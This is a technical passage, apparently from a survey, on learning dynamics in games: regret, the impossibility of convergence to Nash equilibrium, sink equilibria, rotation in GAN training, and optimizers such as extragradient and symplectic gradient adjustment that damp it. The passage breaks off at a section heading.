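In Matching Pennies, let a = ln[x/(1 − x)] and b = ln[y/(1 − y)] be the score differences. The sum of divergences is ln cosh(a/2) + ln cosh(b/2), which is strictly convex. As in rock-paper-scissors, each discrete step follows a tangent to the orbit and lands outside it. The sum therefore rises with each step, and play spirals outward.

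Near equilibrium, each step of size h multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, one lap around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps, and the distance doubles in about 139 steps.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that the divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium never falls in any zero-sum game, so play moves toward the boundary. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung independently found the same drift. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it.

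Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, studied how the volume of a patch of scores changes. In Matching Pennies each step multiplies the patch's area by

1 + 16h²x(1 − x)y(1 − y),

which always exceeds 1 while both players mix. They prove that volume grows exponentially in zero-sum games, and that the time in which a small difference between starting points doubles is at most of order 1/h². They call this chaos.

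This is a weaker kind of chaos than the one Sato and colleagues found. An ordinary outward spiral also separates nearby starting points exponentially, yet it is easy to predict. In Matching Pennies, the expansion near equilibrium is exactly that of a spiral, and it fades as play nears the boundary. In the rock-paper-scissors simulations, by contrast, trajectories separate while staying in a bounded region, so they must keep folding back among each other.

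### Regret

A player's regret is the gap between their average payoff so far and what the best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents' moves. The divergence that circulates in Matching Pennies also bounds regret. For any fixed strategy p, integrating its rate of change gives

total payoff of p − player's total payoff = D(p, start) − D(p, now),

where D is the divergence of the player's strategy from p. Since D is never negative, the right side is at most D(p, start). If the player starts with equal probabilities on n actions, this is at most ln n, so after time t the regret is at most (ln n)/t. With three actions, it is at most 0.011 after 100 time units. The argument makes no assumption about the opponent, who may be another learner, a fixed program or a cheat.

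In discrete time, each step can add a little to the divergence. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and step size h, the bound on average regret after T rounds becomes (ln n)/(hT) + h/2. If the number of rounds is known in advance, the best step size makes this √(2 ln n/T), which falls more slowly than the continuous-time bound.

Players can have low regret even when their play moves away from equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* analyses gradient learning with a fixed step size when both players have two actions. The players move away from equilibrium, and after a finite number of rounds at least one of them always plays a pure strategy. Their total regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

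### Time averages and whose objective they serve

When we add the two players' average regrets in a zero-sum game, the payoffs they received cancel. The sum is therefore the most Row could earn against Column's average strategy, minus the least Row's average strategy could earn against any strategy of Column's. This difference, called the duality gap, is zero only when the two average strategies form an equilibrium. So if both average regrets go to zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium play.

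Suppose Row starts Matching Pennies with an 80% chance of heads and Column with 50%. Their average regrets after time t are at most (ln 5)/t and (ln 2)/t. At t = 100 these bounds add up to 0.023, so neither player could gain more than that by deviating from their time-averaged strategies. But Row keeps returning to an 80% chance of heads, and an opponent who knew Row's strategy could then win 0.6 per round.

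The averages converge because a bounded total is divided by an ever larger t, while the motion itself stays the same. After each complete lap, both averages are exactly ½ and the gap is zero. The gap becomes positive again as the next lap begins, so it is not a Lyapunov function.

The rule serves each player's objective of doing no worse than the best fixed action. A small duality gap is mainly useful to someone who runs both players as a program to solve the game and keeps only the averages. People affected by the play itself may gain nothing from the small gap. For example, Cheung and Piliouras describe two political parties whose average position is moderate while their actual positions swing between extremes.

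### Why low regret is weak in other games

When payoffs do not sum to zero, low regret implies only that the distribution of past play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over action profiles under which no player would gain by always playing one fixed action instead.

This condition allows obviously bad play. Suppose two people get 1 each if they meet at the same café and 0 otherwise, and each can travel by bus for free or by taxi for 0.1. Both take taxis, to one café on odd days and to the other on even days, and earn 0.9 a day. The best fixed action, taking the bus to the same café every day, earns an average of 0.5 because the other person is there half the time. Each player's regret averages −0.4 a day, yet both waste 0.1 every day. Exponential weights would eventually stop taking taxis, because the total score for taking the bus to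 either café grows by 0.1 a day more than the score for taking a taxi there, but low regret alone does not ensure this. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

Averages can also fail to converge. In fictitious play, which is follow-the-regularized-leader without the regularizer, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past play. The averages approach equilibrium in zero-sum games, but in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game where they do not. Row and Column each choose 1, 2 or 3. Row gets 1 if the numbers match, Column gets 1 if Column's number is the next one after Row's (with 1 following 3), and every other payoff is 0.

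From (1, 1), Column gains by moving to 2, then Row gains by following to 2, then Column moves to 3, and so on through six profiles. In fictitious play, each stay at a profile lasts longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so recent play always dominates the average and the average keeps cycling too. The players' payoffs sum to 1 in every round of the cycle, compared with ⅔ at the only Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random.

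### Random games

Simulations of random games show how common such behaviour might be. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two-player games with many actions in which players learn from experience. They found complex dynamics over a large range of parameters, with chaotic attractors of such high dimension that the strategies moved effectively at random.

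Attractors can exist in these simulations because the players forget. When players give old payoffs less weight, a region of possible scores tends to shrink, and *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports that memory decay can replace the volume-preserving motion with limit cycles and chaotic attractors. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) reproduced Galla and Farmer's two-player results and found that complex dynamics were more likely when there were more players, when players forgot slowly, or when they responded strongly to differences in score. Negatively correlated payoffs led to a limit cycle or chaos, while positively correlated payoffs led to many different resting points.

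*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), by Marco Pangallo and colleagues, relates convergence to best-reply cycles, in which players who take turns switching to their best reply go around forever. We can count how many to expect. If all payoffs are independent and each player has N actions, each action has a random best reply. The expected number of cycles that involve k actions of each player is

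(1/k)[(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)···(1 − (k − 1)/N)]².

The expected number of cycles with k = 1, which are pure equilibria, is 1 for every N. The expected number of longer cycles is 1/8 for N = 2, about 0.24 for N = 3 and about 1.35 for N = 50. On average, larger games therefore have more cycles that can trap learners but no more pure equilibria. Negative correlation between the players' payoffs makes pure equilibria rarer. These figures are for games with random payoffs, and games that people design or encounter may have far fewer cycles.

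### What the impossibility theorems exclude

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on their own payoffs but not on the other players'. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule based only on current strategies converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has a single equilibrium.

The argument uses games in which three players have two actions each and mix between them at equilibrium. When the other two play their equilibrium strategies, the first player is indifferent between actions. A small change to the others' payoffs can therefore create a new equilibrium in which only the first player's mixture is slightly different. A convergent rule must leave play unchanged at this new equilibrium. The first player's rule does not depend on the others' payoffs, so it must also leave that mixture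 unchanged in the original game. The same reasoning applies to each player, so a small change in a player's own strategy alone does not affect that player's adjustment, and the diagonal entries of the Jacobian at the equilibrium are zero. The Jacobian's eigenvalues sum to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, and the equilibrium does not robustly attract nearby play.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that the rule be uncoupled. Its theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule without memory, and uses a broad notion of recurrence called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the motion, with arbitrarily small jumps added, can return to it. Conley proved that every such process has a function that falls along trajectories everywhere outside the chain recurrent set. In Matching Pennies under the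 replicator equation, every state is chain recurrent, so the function is constant.

Milionis and colleagues asked whether a rule's chain recurrent states could be exactly the Nash equilibria in every game. They proved that this is impossible for one game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. Under such a rule, the loop would attract the entire strategy space. But a set that attracts the whole space must have the same kinds of holes as the space, and the strategy space, unlike the loop, has no hole.

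Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem excludes only rules with a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere outside the equilibria and takes the same value on all equilibria that are connected to one another. A rule that picks one equilibrium in advance and moves straight toward it still converges from every starting point in every game. The abstract of the paper that proves the theorem therefore makes a broader claim than the theorem supports when it concludes that in some games any dynamics must have starting points that do not end up at a Nash equilibrium.

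The game in the proof is also exceptional, because almost all games have only isolated equilibria. For those games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their standard. The rule moves play toward one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to how much the players could still gain by deviating, so every other equilibrium is also a rest point.

They show that the impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria, on a set of games with positive measure. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy, and the result covers amounts up to about 0.09 of the range of payoffs. But they require every approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent, so a rule that goes straight to an exact equilibrium fails, even though an exact equilibrium is also an approximate one. Their theorem also excludes rules that use randomness. In 2006, Hart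 and Mas-Colell gave an uncoupled random rule that almost certainly reaches an approximate equilibrium.

Rules that move toward a chosen equilibrium are poor models of learning because someone must first compute the equilibrium, a problem believed to have no fast algorithm. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this computational difficulty is the real obstacle. They propose that if some rule converged in every game and each step were quick to compute, equilibria could be computed quickly too. The conjecture is hard to prove because such a rule might still need exponentially many steps.

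They do prove a related result for rules that have a Lyapunov function, which falls as play approaches equilibrium, when both the rule and the function are quick to compute. Such a rule could work in all games only if finding an equilibrium were no harder than continuous local search, a class of problems in which one follows a computable function downhill. Most researchers doubt that finding an equilibrium is that easy. The main difficulty is therefore whether the players or an observer can compute such a function, rather than whether one exists.

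### Sink equilibria

If learning need not reach a Nash equilibrium, the sets it does reach may describe a game's outcome better. The preference graph is the graph of action profiles from the potential–harmonic decomposition, with each edge pointing toward the profile that the deviating player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles where following the edges can lead from any profile to any other in the set, but never out of it. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and an algorithm can find them in almost linear time. A strict pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. The only sink equilibrium in Shapley's game is the six-profile cycle.

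An attractor is a smallest set that draws in every state near it. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames showed in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. They conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. A stronger conjecture was that each attractor is exactly the content of a sink equilibrium, which is the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to pure profiles in that equilibrium. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) refuted both conjectures.

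Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), a single switch by any player reaches a profile that no one wants to leave. No sequence of improving switches leads on to (1, 1, 1). But if all three choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation gives

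w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

This is never negative, so play moves from near 0 up to ½, and from just above ½ up to 1. An attractor must contain everything that play can reach from arbitrarily close to it, so any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) also contains the point where w = ½, and hence (1, 1, 1). The rest of the game places these two profiles in different sink equilibria, so one attractor contains both equilibria. The graph does not show this route because each arrow records a switch by one player, while replicator players all adjust at once. Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted the conjecture for two players with a longer chain of such routes.

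They also proved that the content of a sink equilibrium in a two-player game is an attractor if it meets a condition called pseudoconvexity. The condition applies to every choice of two actions per player for which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. At the profile diagonally opposite the one outside the sink equilibrium, the gains on arrows leading in must be at least as large as the gains on arrows leading out. Under this condition, the total probability of the sink equilibrium's profiles rises whenever it is close to 1. Shapley's cycle meets the condition because every switch around the cycle gains 1. Two-player zero-sum games always meet it.

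Even where the result holds, it may barely narrow down where play goes. In Matching Pennies, the sink equilibrium consists of all four profiles, so its content is the whole strategy space. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a two-by-three game in which one of Column's actions is strictly dominated. From every starting point where both players use all their actions, the probability of that action goes to zero, and play ends up among the other four profiles. The only attractor is still the whole strategy space, because play that starts close enough to the edge takes arbitrarily long to leave it.

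## Cycling in the training of generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed losses. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images. The discriminator scores samples, and training pushes its scores up for generated samples and down for real ones. GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, soon became a leading way to generate images, but training often failed. One popular explanation was that the two networks circle an equilibrium, as learners do in zero-sum games.

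Let θ stand for the generator's weights and ψ for the discriminator's. The original objective is

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))], with f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)),

where G(z) is a generated sample, x a real one, D the discriminator's score and E an average. The generator moves down L and the discriminator moves up it, so θ′ = −∂L/∂θ and ψ′ = ∂L/∂ψ. As in the earlier two-player spiral, the two cross-partials have opposite signs, −∂²L/∂θ∂ψ and ∂²L/∂θ∂ψ. The joint motion is therefore not the Euclidean gradient of either network's loss, or of any other function, unless neither network's slope depends on the other's weights.

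### Gradient steps on xy

In the simplest game of this kind, one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. In continuous time, this is the earlier two-player spiral with a = 0 and w = 1, so the players circle the origin. In discrete steps, the outcome depends on whether the players move at the same time or take turns.

If the players update simultaneously, a step of size h takes (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx), which multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1.005, and 1,000 steps multiply it by about 145. Near equilibrium this is the same outward spiral as in Matching Pennies, but the xy game has no boundary where the spiral slows down.

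If the players alternate, y is updated using the new value of x and becomes y + h(x − hy). The quantity x² + y² − hxy then stays constant, so for any h below 2 all the steps land on one ellipse. With h = 0.1, the distance from the origin varies by only about 5%. Alternating steps therefore prevent the outward spiral, but the players still don't converge to equilibrium.

### The Dirac-GAN and gradient penalties

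*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to almost the same game. In its Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator's score is D(x) = ψx. The objective is f(θψ) + f(0), which is the xy game when f(t) = t.

Suppose θ starts positive. The discriminator raises its slope ψ to give θ a higher score, and the generator moves down that slope toward 0. When θ reaches 0, ψ is at its largest, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the process repeats from the other side.

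With the original f, the equations are θ′ = −f′(θψ)ψ and ψ′ = f′(θψ)θ, so θ² + ψ² is conserved. Since f′(0) = ½, the eigenvalues at equilibrium are ±½i, and small orbits take about 12.6 time units. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous steps move the parameters outward from every starting point at every step size. In their simulations, the parameters kept circling under alternating steps.

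A gradient penalty makes steep slopes costly for the discriminator. In the Dirac-GAN it subtracts ½γψ² from the discriminator's objective, which adds −γψ to ψ′. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1),

and for every positive γ their real parts are negative. Training then converges from nearby starting points if the steps are small enough. For γ up to 1, simultaneous steps must be smaller than 4γ, so a weak penalty requires small steps. The penalty acts like friction on a spring: θ² + ψ² now changes at the rate −2γψ², so it is a Lyapunov function but not a strict one.

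Mescheder and colleagues describe the field near equilibrium as free of rotation once γ reaches 1, because the eigenvalues are then real. But the penalty changes only a diagonal entry of the Jacobian, so the antisymmetric part is the same nonzero matrix for every γ, and the field is never a Euclidean gradient. By the earlier eigenvalue conditions, the linearised field is a gradient in some other constant metric when γ is greater than 1, but not when γ equals 1, where the Jacobian is not diagonalisable.

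For general GANs, they studied two penalties on the squared norm of the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the sample. R1 penalizes this gradient at real samples, and R2 at generated ones. Under some regularity conditions, either penalty makes training converge if it starts close to an equilibrium at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had already proved local convergence without a penalty for data spread smoothly through the whole space. The Dirac-GAN's failure therefore requires data confined to a lower-dimensional set, as image data probably are.

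### Measuring rotation in trained GANs

Berard and colleagues tested whether realistic GANs also rotate. They trained GANs with each of two losses on three datasets: 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. The non-saturating loss changes the generator's objective so that it still has a usable slope when the discriminator reliably distinguishes generated samples from real ones. WGAN-GP replaces f with f(t) = t and penalizes the discriminator when the size of its gradient differs from 1.

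They measured the path-angle along a straight line through weight space, from the random initial weights to a little beyond the best-performing weights. At each point, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the line and the joint field of the two gradients. If the field only attracts, the cosine changes sign as the line passes the equilibrium. If the field only rotates, it is nearly perpendicular to the line, so the cosine is near zero except close to the equilibrium. There the cosine has a bump, because the line slightly misses the equilibrium and the field runs parallel to the line at the nearest point.

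Every combination of loss and dataset produced a bump. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the bump came with a change of sign, which indicates both rotation and attraction.

Berard and colleagues also calculated the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best-performing weights, and many had large imaginary parts. With the non-saturating loss, the complex eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, where rotation dominates. With WGAN-GP, they spread further toward the side that indicates attraction. Most of these points were stable, and the unstable ones performed similarly.

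At a local Nash equilibrium, neither network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own weights. To test for this, Berard and colleagues calculated the largest eigenvalues of each network's matrix of second derivatives. The generator was at a saddle point every time, with directions in which its loss curved downward. The discriminator was also at a saddle point on CIFAR10 with the non-saturating loss. These GANs performed well even though they were not at local Nash equilibria.

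A stable resting point of this kind is possible even in a game with two numbers. Let x minimize and y maximize

−½x² + 3xy − y².

Suppose the first player chooses x to lower the loss −x²/2 + 3xy − y², and the second chooses y to raise it. If both follow their gradients, x′ = x − 3y and y′ = 3x − 2y. The eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 2.6i, so x and y spiral in to the origin. But if y stayed at 0, the first player could lower the loss by moving x in either direction. The origin is stable only because y responds to x, and without the term 3xy, x would keep moving away from it. Berard and colleagues call this dynamic stability and compare it to a ball held in place by a rotating saddle. Rotation can therefore help to keep training stable.

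### Was rotation the main cause of failure?

Berard and colleagues conclude that rotation is part of the reason GANs are hard to train. Their most direct evidence comes from the mixture of bell curves, where training was unstable with plain gradient descent but settled with extragradient, a method that damps rotation. However, they measured path-angles and eigenvalues only in GANs that had trained well. These measurements show that rotation is compatible with good performance, but without similar measurements from failed runs, they cannot show that rotation caused the failures.

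WGAN-GP's good results on images are also hard to reconcile with the idea that rotation was the main problem. Mescheder and colleagues found that the method does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, because it pushes the discriminator's slope toward 1 when the equilibrium requires 0.

Vanishing gradients are a separate problem from cycling and stall the generator. The slope of f at a score D is 1/(1 + e^D). If the discriminator confidently gives a generated sample a score of 10, the slope is about 0.00005 and the generator barely moves. The non-saturating loss addresses this because its slope, 1/(1 + e^(−D)), is nearly 1 at the same score. In the Dirac-GAN, it leaves the eigenvalues at ±½i, so it doesn't change the rotation near equilibrium.

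In mode collapse, the generator produces only some of the kinds of sample in the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from instability using StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits in 1,000 ways. It compares the classic loss with Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic loss, f(D(G(z)) − D(x)), which scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

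| Loss | R1 only | R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | diverged | 693 of 1,000 combinations |
| Relativistic | diverged | all 1,000 combinations |

With both penalties, the classic loss trained stably but missed almost a third of the combinations. Huang and colleagues explain that the classic loss lets the generator succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, even if it leaves out whole categories. The relativistic loss prevents this by comparing samples in pairs. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so both losses depend on the weights only through f(θψ) and produce the same rotation. The relativistic loss therefore fixed mode collapse without changing the kind of rotation seen in the Dirac-GAN.

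The runs with R1 alone could diverge despite R1's convergence guarantee because that guarantee holds only near equilibrium, and training starts far from it. When these runs diverged, the discriminator's gradients on generated samples exploded. Adding R2, which penalizes those gradients, stabilized training.

Rotation occurs in GANs, and damping it can help training. But training also failed in ways that rotation does not explain, and none of these experiments shows that rotation was the main cause of the failures.

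### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss and both penalties with a modern network design to make R3GAN, which dropped many of the tricks that earlier GANs had relied on. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On 256-pixel images of faces, R3GAN scored 2.75, while StyleGAN2, a standard earlier GAN, scored 3.78. On 64-pixel ImageNet photographs, R3GAN scored 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 in 79 passes. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

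Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, had by then displaced GANs in most image generation. Adversarial training is now often used to speed them up. In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to do the work of a diffusion model in one or a few steps, while a discriminator compares its output with real images or with the original model's output. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists versions for images and video. *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) uses the relativistic loss because adversarial objectives preserve fine detail when there are few steps. Many systems add another loss. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), for example, adds one that matches the distribution of the student's outputs to that of the original model.

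Instability is still a concern. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) avoids a separate discriminator because having one can destabilize training and adds overhead. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) notes that the generator's objective changes whenever the discriminator does, and that gradients can explode when the discriminator is nearly perfect. In contrast, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports reliable training across a range of network sizes after adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and adding training signals at intermediate layers.

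Researchers still report cycling. *Learning Kinetic Monte Carlo stochastic dynamics with Deep Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes persistent oscillations around equilibrium in a GAN that simulates physical processes. Its remedy is to save the last 1,000 generators produced during training and pick one at random at each simulated time step. This resembles using average strategies in zero-sum games.

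A conserved quantity lets the Dirac-GAN orbit in circles of every size, so its orbits are not limit cycles, although *Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) describes it as stuck in one. Luo, Chen and Zhu also trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, on CIFAR10 for a week. Its FID ended at 3.37 and oscillated over a range of 0.24 on the last day. With their best damping settings, the FID was 2.91 and the range was 0.02. The quality of the images fluctuated less with damping, but FID doesn't measure whether the networks' weights were rotating.

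An oscillating FID can have causes other than cycling. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) distilled the text-to-image model SDXL into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss. Training improved quickly at first, then the FID oscillated and slowly got worse. The discriminator's input was a random mixture of features from a fixed recognition network, and the mixture was chosen once at the start. While the FID worsened, the discriminator's sensitivity to each feature barely changed, and the gap between its average scores for real and generated images stayed at about 5. With a newly drawn mixture, the gap fell to about 0.

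Li and colleagues conclude that both networks had adapted to one mixture. Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline, and the final model reached an FID of 11.03, better than the multi-step original. If rotation had caused the oscillation, the discriminator should have kept changing along with the generator, but its summary measures hardly changed. Those measures could miss rotation in other directions.

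Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, propose another cause. Many different generators can produce the same distribution of images from the same noise, and the adversarial loss does not favour any of them, so the generator keeps drifting among them. They added a loss term that penalises the distance between each noise input and the image it becomes, which in theory singles out one generator. In a one-dimensional test, ordinary GANs learned a different mapping from each random start, while the new method always learned the same one. The method also trained standard transformer networks, on which their ordinary GAN training had diverged, and reached an FID of 2.38 in one step on 256-pixel ImageNet images. It still uses both the R1 and R2 gradient penalties.

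## Algorithms that damp rotation

If both players of the xy game take plain gradient steps at the same time, they spiral outward. Several algorithms make them spiral inward by adding a pull toward the equilibrium, but some of these algorithms also pull toward points that no player would accept as a solution.

### Step size and rotation

Let z be the joint state, v(z) its velocity when each player moves down their own loss, and J the Jacobian of v. Near an equilibrium, a plain step from z to z + hv(z) multiplies the part of the displacement with eigenvalue λ by 1 + hλ. If λ = −a ± iw with a positive, the size of this factor is below 1 only when

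h < 2a/(a² + w²),

as Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger showed in *The Numerics of GANs* (2017). With a = 1 and no rotation, any step below 2 converges. With w = 10 the limit is about 0.02, and with a = 0 no step size works.

An implicit step uses the velocity at the point where the step ends: z_{t+1} = z_t + hv(z_{t+1}). Its factor is 1/(1 − hλ). In the xy game, where λ = ±i, the factor's size is 1/√(1 + h²), which is below 1 for every step size h > 0. But the players would have to know where they will all end up before they move. Extragradient and optimistic steps use an estimate instead.

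### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, measures the velocity there, and then uses that velocity to move from the original point:

z_{t+½} = z_t + hv(z_t)
z_{t+1} = z_t + hv(z_{t+½}).

The factor is 1 + hλ + h²λ². When λ is imaginary, λ² is negative, so the last term turns rotation into a pull toward the equilibrium. In the xy game, the factor is 1 − h² ± ih, and its size is √(1 − h² + h⁴). With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.995, so 1,000 steps multiply it by about 0.007.

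An optimistic step guesses the next velocity from the last two:

z_{t+1} = z_t + 2hv(z_t) − hv(z_{t−1}).

This rule needs only one new velocity per step, while extragradient needs two. Because it also uses the previous velocity, each eigenvalue λ gives two factors μ, the solutions of μ² = (1 + 2hλ)μ − hλ. In the xy game with h = 0.1, one factor has size 0.1, so its effect soon disappears. The other has size 0.9949, almost the same as for extragradient.

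### Negative and complex momentum

Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous displacement to each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t + hv(z_t) + β(z_t − z_{t−1}).

Positive momentum often speeds up ordinary gradient descent, but in the xy game it makes the outward spiral faster. If the players move simultaneously and h is small, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 + h²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³. This exceeds 1 for every β between −1 and 1, so negative momentum slows the spiral without reversing it.

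If the players alternate updates, the multiplier is about 1 + 2βh²/(1 − β)³. Without momentum (β = 0) the players stay on an ellipse, and with negative momentum (β < 0) they converge. Gauthier Gidel and colleagues proposed combining alternating updates with negative momentum for GANs in 2018.

Jonathan Lorraine and colleagues later made β a complex number, which allows convergence with simultaneous moves. The players keep a running total m and use only its real part:

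m_{t+1} = βm_t + v(z_t)
z_{t+1} = z_t + h Re(m_{t+1}).

With β = 0.8i, the current velocity has weight 1, the previous one 0, and the one before that −0.64. The rule therefore subtracts an old velocity, much as an optimistic step does.

| Method on the xy game, h = 0.1 | Long-run factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.0050 | 145 |
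| Simultaneous, β = −½ | 1.0007 | 2.1 |
| Simultaneous, β = 0.8i | 0.9989 | 0.35 |
| Alternating, β = −½ | 0.9985 | 0.23 |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.9949 | 0.006 |

### Consensus optimization

At an equilibrium the velocity is zero, so one way to find an equilibrium is to minimize L = ½|v|². Mescheder and colleagues found that minimizing L alone worked poorly in practice. Their method, consensus optimization, adds descent on L to the players' ordinary motion:

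z′ = v − γ∇L, with ∇L = Jᵀv.

In the xy game, L is ½(x² + y²), so the added term points straight at the origin and the eigenvalues change from ±i to −γ ± i. If γ equals the step size h, a consensus step is the same as an extragradient step. But γ need not shrink with h. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the origin by about 0.91.

On a GAN that had to learn eight narrow bell curves arranged in a circle, simultaneous gradient steps left the generator jumping from one curve to another throughout 20,000 steps. Consensus optimization converged smoothly, and near the equilibrium the eigenvalues had moved away from the imaginary axis, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR10, consensus optimization kept both networks' losses almost constant, but the images scored only slightly better than those from alternating steps with batch normalization, a standard stabilizing technique.

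Consensus optimization pulls the players toward every equilibrium, including bad ones, because L is zero at all of them. Suppose both players have the loss −½κ(x² + y²), with κ positive, so that the origin is the worst point for both. Plain gradient steps move away from the origin, but consensus optimization changes the eigenvalue there from κ to κ − γκ². If γ exceeds 1/κ, the players converge to the maximum of their shared loss. Extragradient still moves away from the origin, because each step multiplies the distance from it by 1 + hκ + h²κ², which is greater than 1.

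### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, avoid this failure by using only the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. They write J = S + A, where S is symmetric and A antisymmetric. The game is a potential game if A is zero everywhere, and they call it a Hamiltonian game if S is zero everywhere, after the equations of mechanics in which energy is constant. A Hamiltonian game conserves ½|v|², because this quantity changes at the rate vᵀJv = vᵀAv, which is zero when A is antisymmetric.

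Bilinear games such as xy are Hamiltonian exactly when they are zero-sum. In general, though, the two classes differ, because a zero-sum game can even be a potential game.

Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) changes the motion to

z′ = v + cAv,

where c sets the strength of the adjustment. Since Av is perpendicular to v, the adjustment bends the path without opposing the original motion. In a potential game it vanishes, so the players continue to descend the potential. In the xy game it is the same as consensus optimization with γ = c.

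For the linear spiral with eigenvalues −a ± iw, the adjusted eigenvalues are

−(a + cw²) ± iw(1 − ac).

With a = 1, w = 10 and c = 0.1, the eigenvalues are −11 ± 9i, and the largest step size that converges rises from about 0.02 to 0.11. In an experiment on this game, Balduzzi and colleagues found that plain gradient steps of 0.032 diverged while SGA converged.

They also compared SGA with an optimistic method on a bilinear game. The optimistic method was faster at its best step size, but they report that it diverged at step sizes outside 0.3 to 1.2, while SGA worked over a wider range. Below 0.3, the optimistic method probably just converged too slowly, since a run counted as successful only if the losses were close to zero after 250 steps. The pull from optimism shrinks with the step size, whereas SGA's does not.

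In a GAN test with 16 bell curves, SGA learned all of them, while simultaneous gradient steps collapsed onto a few. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) added a test on a single bell curve in 75 dimensions. An ordinary GAN learned the correct spread in only one direction, while SGA learned it in nearly all of them. These are small problems, and SGA needs about two extra backward passes through the networks per step. Researchers are still developing low-rank variants of the method, such as *MultiLRSGA* (2026).

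SGA can still converge to an unstable equilibrium if the rotation is strong. When a = −ε, so that the players drift slowly outward, and w = 1, the adjusted real part is ε − c, so the players converge to the equilibrium if c is above ε. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of c where S pushes outward. Their algorithm adds a constant of 0.1 to the test value before taking its sign, to favour stable equilibria. Close to an equilibrium, the test value is so small that this constant determines the sign. With ε = 0.1 and c = ±1, this happens within about 1.2 of the origin, and the algorithm still converges to the unstable equilibrium from there.

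### Splitting the Jacobian does not split the field

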